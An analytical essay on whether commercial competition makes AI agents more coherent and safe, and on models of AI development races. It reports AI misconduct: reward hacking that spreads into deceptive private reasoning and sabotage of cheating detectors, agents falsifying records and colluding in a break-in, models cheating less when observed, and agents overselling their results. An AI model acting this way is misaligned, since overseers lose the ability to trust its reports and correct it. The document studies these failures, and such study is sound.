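In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects mainly to the word "incoherence", which the original paper uses to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. That share doesn't measure how many errors a model makes or how much harm they do. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, yet it is almost always right and could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

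RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that the paper ignores models that deliberately deceive. Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word had caused confusion and revised their summary, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and scattered errors as inconsistent.

One of the researchers disagreed about deception, replying that a scheming model would show bias because it would consistently produce an outcome other than the intended one. A test can measure that bias only if it includes a situation in which the model acts on its own aim, so a model that behaves well in every test has no measured bias.

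The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, though its cause is unclear. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the finding may reflect the questions more than the models. Nearly any of the options can be made to look plausible in a long argument, but only one or two in a short one, so longer answers would vary more no matter who wrote them. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies.

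The models are also more than a year old, and the best agents can now finish much longer tasks. The experiments are fair evidence that the errors of 2025 models became less repeatable as tasks got longer, but weak evidence that the same will be true of agents that companies have since trained specifically for long tasks.

### Do buyers push agents towards coherence?

Some researchers also expect agents to become more coherent on theoretical grounds. Economists and philosophers have long argued that anyone with inconsistent preferences will waste resources, and some AI researchers inferred that advanced AI will tend to pursue goals consistently. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that requiring consistency doesn't rule out any behaviour, because all behaviour is consistent with maximising something. For example, a creature twitching on the ground might want exactly that series of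 twitches.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the demand can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could invent a preference that this sequence satisfies perfectly. But if the assistant is really supposed to save money and get a good membership, it is wasting a dollar a week, so someone has a reason to change the assistant.

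Grace describes three ways this pressure could work. An agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She thinks the resulting agent would usually resemble the original but have fewer internal conflicts, so it would pursue its goals more forcefully. Similarly, a company that replaces its chief executive every few weeks wastes effort reversing earlier decisions, and it would get further by keeping any one of those executives. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. She points out that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

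Buyers of long-running agents seem to supply some of this pressure. They pay for finished work, and an agent that keeps changing direction doesn't finish. Agents can complete increasingly long tasks, and goal drift has nearly disappeared in simple tests, as we would expect if developers were responding to that demand.

One of the Hot Mess researchers argues that AI companies work to reduce the total number of errors and ignore whether the remaining ones come from bias or variance. That is probably right about what companies intend, but buyers' complaints can still change the proportion of each. Suppose an agent fails at random on 20% of its tasks and, on another 2%, pursues a wrong goal without the buyer noticing. Competition cuts the random failures to 1% and leaves the others unchanged. The agent now fails on 3% of tasks instead of 22%, so buyers are much better off, but the share of failures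 that come from a wrong goal has risen from 9% to 67%.

This example assumes that buyers can't see the wrong goal. Sometimes they can, as with rigged coding tests, and then competitive pressure works against both reliability and goal-stability failures.

### A dependable agent with the wrong goal

Menon and colleagues, who studied goal drift, and Rabanser and colleagues, who studied reliability, both warn that an agent that holds firmly to its goal will hold just as firmly to a wrong goal. Reliability helps an agent carry out any plan, including a harmful one.

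Suppose a harmful plan takes 100 steps and fails if the agent gets any of them wrong. An agent that gets 90% of steps right would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. If each failed attempt left traces, its owner would get tens of thousands of warnings, on average, before the first success. At 99% per step, the agent would succeed 37% of the time, and its owner would get fewer than two warnings on average. Improvements that customers would welcome on ordinary work would therefore remove most of the warnings.

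On the other hand, a consistent fault is easier to find and fix. If an agent lies about a failed payment every time, one test with a failed payment will reveal it. If it lies in only 2% of such cases, a tester would need about 150 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a lie, and would have to repeat them after each attempted repair to check whether it had worked. Engineers generally prefer bugs they can reproduce, and a wrong goal should likewise be easier to correct if the agent pursues it consistently.

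Greater reliability makes a wrong goal easier to correct if someone can create the situation that triggers it and the agent behaves in that test as it would in real use, but harder if the agent hides the goal as consistently as it does everything else. Correction also depends on whether training that removes visible faults removes hidden ones too.

### When one fault causes another

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) is the most direct test of this so far. The researchers began with a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that the test software treats as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks they knew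 were vulnerable to such tricks.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it about its goals, its private reasoning in about half of its answers described hiding its real aims from them. They also asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

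The researchers then tried Anthropic's usual safety training, in which people or other models reward good answers in ordinary conversation. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A customer who used it only as a chatbot would have thought the problem was solved. We would expect this pattern if companies corrected the faults their customers complained about without finding the causes.

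Three other measures worked better. The first was to stop the cheating itself, for instance by penalising it in training. The second was to make the safety training more varied by including agent work as well as conversation. The third was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks because it would help the researchers understand their tests. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This is probably because a model trained to do something it takes to be forbidden also learns to be the kind of system that does forbidden things, and it doesn't learn this when it has permission. Anthropic said it had begun using the method in training its own models.

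These results partly support the view that competition helps. Programmers complained about rigged tests because the tests cost them time, and a company that stopped the rigging in training would also have prevented sabotage that no customer had seen. But the safety training shows that a company can satisfy customers with a repair that leaves the hidden fault in place. Telling the model that it may cheat reduces the hidden fault but leaves the visible one, so a company would do this only if it cared about the hidden fault for reasons other than customer demand.

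MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating was easy, so their results show what can happen but not how often. Scott Alexander writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a small but growing body of research has found that misbehaviour learned on automatically scored tasks doesn't immediately spread to very different situations. He calls this great news, although it weakens his own argument for worrying about AI. If he is right, developers have less to fear from a single badly designed test, but good behaviour learned on such tasks may not spread very far either.

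### Is alignment like aviation safety?

Alexander made that concession in an argument with Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger who had been criticising AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI to study alignment before going further. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker says he expects alignment to work like aviation safety. "There is no grand theory of why airplanes crash," he writes, and engineers make flying safer by dealing with one problem at a time. If metal fatigue causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections. Engineers also test in advance, add backups and watch for warning signs, so they needn't wait for a crash.

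His argument starts from the premise that researchers can learn little about a technology that doesn't exist yet. He notes that people who wrote about AI risk in the 2000s did not foresee machine learning. He also sees no basic difference between training an AI to write code and training it not to kill people, so "an aligned AI is simply a capable one". And he expects AIs to monitor other AIs successfully, even if nobody understands how they work inside. The comparison with aircraft also needs the unstated premise that problems will appear while people can still fix them.

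Some specialists have become nearly as optimistic. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

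Alexander asks whether Decker's method would work on Decker. He imagines Decker as the slave of demons who are physically powerful but very slow. They beat Decker whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons plan to make a million copies of him and give them all superhuman strength. They aren't worried about a revolt, because beatings have corrected every problem so far. One demon trusts the market, since slave traders will have to buy insurance and insurers will charge more for badly trained slaves. But insurers can only judge the slaves by how they behaved while they were weak.

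This argument depends on premises about AI that Decker's comparison leaves out. It assumes that an AI has aims it carries from one situation to another, that it can tell whether people can still correct it, and that training can teach it to avoid getting caught instead of to share its trainers' aims. Alexander compares training to punishing children for stealing biscuits. One child comes to accept the rule, another becomes frightened of biscuits, and a third learns to steal when nobody is looking. We can't tell from the punishment alone which of these has happened.

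If Alexander's premises hold, testing gives much weaker evidence about an AI than about an aircraft. If an aircraft part passes 1,000 independent tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time under those conditions. But suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI would behave well only while people could correct it. The AI would pass all 1,000 tests either way, so the chance would still be 10% afterward. One of Decker's readers made the related point that aviation safety has also had to deal with hijackers, who looked for assumptions that nobody had thought to check. Security measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost far more than engine inspections and are still changing.

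### What the evidence supports

Alexander's main evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Investigators found 96 agents with falsified records of their actions. The agents knew the attack was outside their task, and the models had already been through ordinary alignment training. Alexander points out that aircraft in a wind tunnel do not work together to falsify their records. The break-in counts strongly against treating such failures as independent faults in a machine.

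It is much weaker evidence that AIs will wait until people can no longer correct them. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring system and took few steps to hide from humans, whom they hardly seemed to consider. Alexander accepts this, and thinks a revolt would also require a longer task, greater ability and a clearer understanding that people would interfere. Some of that understanding may be developing, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less in peralice's tests when the prompt described the task as a benchmark of agents' behaviour. But behaving better under observation still falls far short of planning to seize control.

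Decker's view has support too. Goal drift, flattery and the rigging of coding tests became less common in at least some models after people noticed them and developers worked on them. A commenter on Decker's essay suggests that both sides expect future AI to behave much like current AI with more ability, but disagree about whether current AI already does what people want. The evidence mostly favours Decker on work that customers can check, but Greenblatt's experience with agents that oversold their results favours Alexander on work that they can't.

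The premise that AIs can monitor each other has mixed support. Monitors catch many kinds of misbehaviour, including nearly all the complicated escapes in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated with each other against OpenAI's intentions, so a monitor built on the same model might not always report them.

Aviation took decades to reach a rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights, according to Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). The post concludes that people can't rely on existing institutions alone to make AI safe, because AI is improving much faster than markets and other institutions can adapt. An airline can ground a type of aircraft after a crash, but patching AI requires that the world survive the first failure in a condition to learn from it.

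The two sides disagree about how soon that might stop being true. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in, wrote afterwards that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Alexander quotes her as expecting that within six months the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because it lacks the robots it would need to survive without people. Both could be right, since a hidden copy inside a company might do serious damage without threatening humanity. Decker published the essay on 2 November. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored it, which he says did not influence his views.

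In the same essay Decker accepts that an AI might evade its monitors for long enough to cause a disaster. He also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, because the AIs that check other AIs could be scheming too. He compares this to language, where we can never prove that another person means the same thing by a word as we do, but we communicate well enough. To him this is a reason not to pause, since a pause until researchers had proof would never end. The same uncertainty means that buyers could not confirm an AI was aligned and would have to take it on trust, as they do a mechanic's repairs.

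Decker doesn't expect competition to make companies take the remaining precautions. Monitoring a model throughout its training costs money, and delaying a release when something looks wrong gives rivals time to catch up. He thinks companies will probably take these precautions out of conviction, and can do so only if they have a lead over their competitors and some market power.

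## Does racing put off work on failures that appear later?

A company competing for customers can launch a better flight-booking agent six months after its rivals and still win customers from them, so it may be worth spending those months on quality. In a race, most of the reward goes to whoever first reaches a milestone, such as an AI that can take over its developer's own research. A developer that stops to work on a failure that would appear only after the milestone loses time and gains nothing from that work before reaching it.

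Even in a pure race, developers have a reason to fix failures that slow their own research, such as agents that abandon experiments. Racing should mainly delay work on failures that neither slow development nor appear before the milestone. Undetectable wrong goals fit that description better than most reliability failures do.

Many specialists think such a race is dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but $100 billion in losses was enough to count. When the experts assumed some practical precautions, they still rated five risks above 10%, but competition was not one of them.

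### Two developers and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each developer has a capability score and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

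A developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When the developers know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

SAFETY = LEAD / ENMITY

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose developer A has a capability of 0.7, developer B has 0.4, and their enmity is 0.5. A's lead is 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and finishes with a score of 0.1. B could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 0.3 chance of success. But if B lets A win, it expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. If A chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, B could win with just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would expect from losing.

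| A's lead | Enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

Knowing more about each other can make the developers less careful. Suppose both capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and enmity is again 0.5. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, both developers take full precautions if neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both know both capabilities, the chance of disaster averages 42%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions.

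The model includes no customers, and each developer chooses only once. It also treats safety as a single quantity, so the disaster could come from an AI that breaks down or from one with the wrong aim. It shows why a close race discourages precautions in general, but not which ones developers would drop first.

### How large is the pressure to arrive first?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closer to the question of goals and delay. In the paper, three companies take AI from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The danger is misalignment, which grows with capability because stronger models are more likely to have unintended goals and are harder to contain. A year of accumulated safety knowledge cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Three-quarters of the danger lies in the second half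 of this progression, which takes only about three months at full speed. A company that hurries therefore develops its most dangerous models with less knowledge of how to make them safe.

Each company weighs the risk that another month's delay would remove against what the company would lose by waiting. Gan divides that loss into three parts and measures them in percentage points of accumulated monthly risk.

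| Reason to hurry | Size | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | Money is worth slightly less if it arrives a month later |
| Shared hazard | 0.50 | Each company counts only a third of the risk its speed adds |
| Contest | 7.5 | Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize |

Companies acting together would accept a month's delay if it reduced risk by 0.25 percentage points, but companies racing each other would accept it only if it reduced risk by about 8.3 points. If three companies are level in a race for a $100 billion prize, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A company that falls a month behind has about a 31.7% chance, so it loses about $1.6 billion in expected winnings.

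| Situation | Computing power used to advance capabilities | Length of the climb | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But if the companies already counted all the risk from their own research, the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. These two figures average 65%, and the average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

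These figures illustrate the argument but do not measure the pressure on real companies. Gan assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, then set the competition in the model strong enough to produce that choice. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, income from customers does not affect the companies' choices, so the model can't show how far the market might restrain them. Delay helps in the model only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Without that growth, slowing down would add months of exposure to dangerous models.

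Extra safety work reduces risk less than it appears to, because it makes speed seem less dangerous. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the companies raced faster, and the risk fell only to 54%. Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord to slow the race, because it lets each company choose its own speed. Restraint by one company also does little to reduce the risk. If that company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

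### Can a high enough risk stop a race?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever either firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

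For example, suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, and that safety advances at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5% a year without any risk. If the risk of disaster from racing is constant, it then determines what happens:

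- **Below 5% a year**, racing pays better than pacing even for the two firms together, so they race.
- **Between 5% and 15%**, both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Either outcome can last.
- **Above 15%**, the firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because the risk outweighs the growth it gives up. Racing without pause is no longer stable, but pacing is.

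This is a reason for hope, but only if the firms are among the victims. In the model, firms ignore any harm to outsiders that leaves their own profits intact, as the breach of the Australian Medicare portal largely did. They also know how large the risk is. Real firms would underestimate the risk of a failure that stays hidden until late, and would behave as though that risk were below the lower threshold.

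Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a new model for a time before deploying it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, pacing can then last only if firms can hide models only briefly. Armstrong and colleagues found almost the opposite, because the developers they modelled could not respond to each other's restraint and learned only how close the race was.

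Distrust can also keep firms racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can't resume development once they stop. If each suspects strongly enough that the other might never stop, both race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if the other did. The paper quotes a January 2026 exchange about a similar problem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

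*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that because a catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser alike, the risk of one doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to move first, and only the fear of losing does. That reasoning works if the catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins and however fast they go, but not if one side can make it less likely by slowing down, as the leading firm can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

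*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AI arrives sooner but with a higher risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

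Joining a race can be rational for a company even if the race leaves it worse off, because staying out would not protect it from the others. Suppose a catastrophe would lose the company 100 and has a 20% chance of happening if the company stays out. Joining raises the chance to 22%, which adds 2 to its expected loss, but also brings a 30% chance of a prize of 10, which is worth 3. The company joins, although it expects to end up 19 worse off than if nobody had raced.

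The three researchers are more hopeful than Gan about leading by example. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, they expect rivals to slow down if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. They also find that when there are few firms, giving each more resources can improve safety, because each then has enough for safety as well as for competing.

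### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online participants as competing technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and usually paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

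Unsafe choices created a risk that the winner would lose everything earned in the race. A winner who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

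Some of this risk-taking made sense. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, two players who always chose Safe would split the prize and earn 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against such an opponent would have a 90% chance of winning the whole prize and would earn about 99 points on average. Choosing Unsafe every time would earn only about 12 points on average.

Players mostly responded to each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After players had chosen Unsafe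 themselves, the pattern tended to reverse. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

Companies might copy each other in the same way, but the experiment is weak evidence about how much. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than alone. The players knew the exact risk and bore all of it themselves, while an AI company may not know the risk and can harm outsiders. A company also answers to investors, customers and regulators, and can spend months on a decision, while the players made theirs in under two minutes.

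### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies let them respond to a competitor's weaker safeguards by changing their own. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and would have to announce the adjustment publicly.

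Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to make such a commitment alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it were leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

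Such conditions could in theory support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps pacing partly because it knows its rival would respond to a breach by racing. This works only if both firms start out pacing and can see what the other is doing.

Companies have also shortened their testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which may be true for the faults those tests cover. But one person who tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Testing that lasts only days is more likely to miss such capabilities, so work on late-appearing failures is among the first to suffer.

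More recent evidence is mixed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outside evaluators longer access. But on 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Both reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

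Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect customers from a dangerous product, but it would also remove customer pressure, since customers can't complain about a model they have never used. The company could still use the model to speed up its research, so the race would continue where rivals and the public could not easily see it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

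### Does safety sell?

If customers paid enough for safety, a careful company could gain sales even if its rivals moved faster. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on this idea, and it advertised to programmers that Claude 4 took shortcuts less often. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, but its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Anthropic lost a very large customer because of the refusal but attracted many small ones. The refusal was about what people may do with AI, though, so it doesn't show that customers would pay for more stable goals.

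The strongest evidence against the idea that greater safety wins customers comes from the companies. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A company that expected greater safety to win customers would have less need for its rivals to slow down too. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita similarly thinks firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics say the leading companies may support government intervention because it could protect them from new competitors.

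### A shared limit

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. A common limit would address the problem in Gan's model, because no company would fall behind by pausing to work on safety.

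The proposal needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. If companies kept publishing such figures for their internal models, rivals could more easily tell whether anyone was racing in secret.

But Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection matters most for goal-stability failures, because reinforcement learning can make models better at recognising tests and at controlling what their written reasoning shows. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore shift effort towards training that makes wrong goals harder to find. On the other hand, models that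 predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and the limit would slow the growth of that ability.
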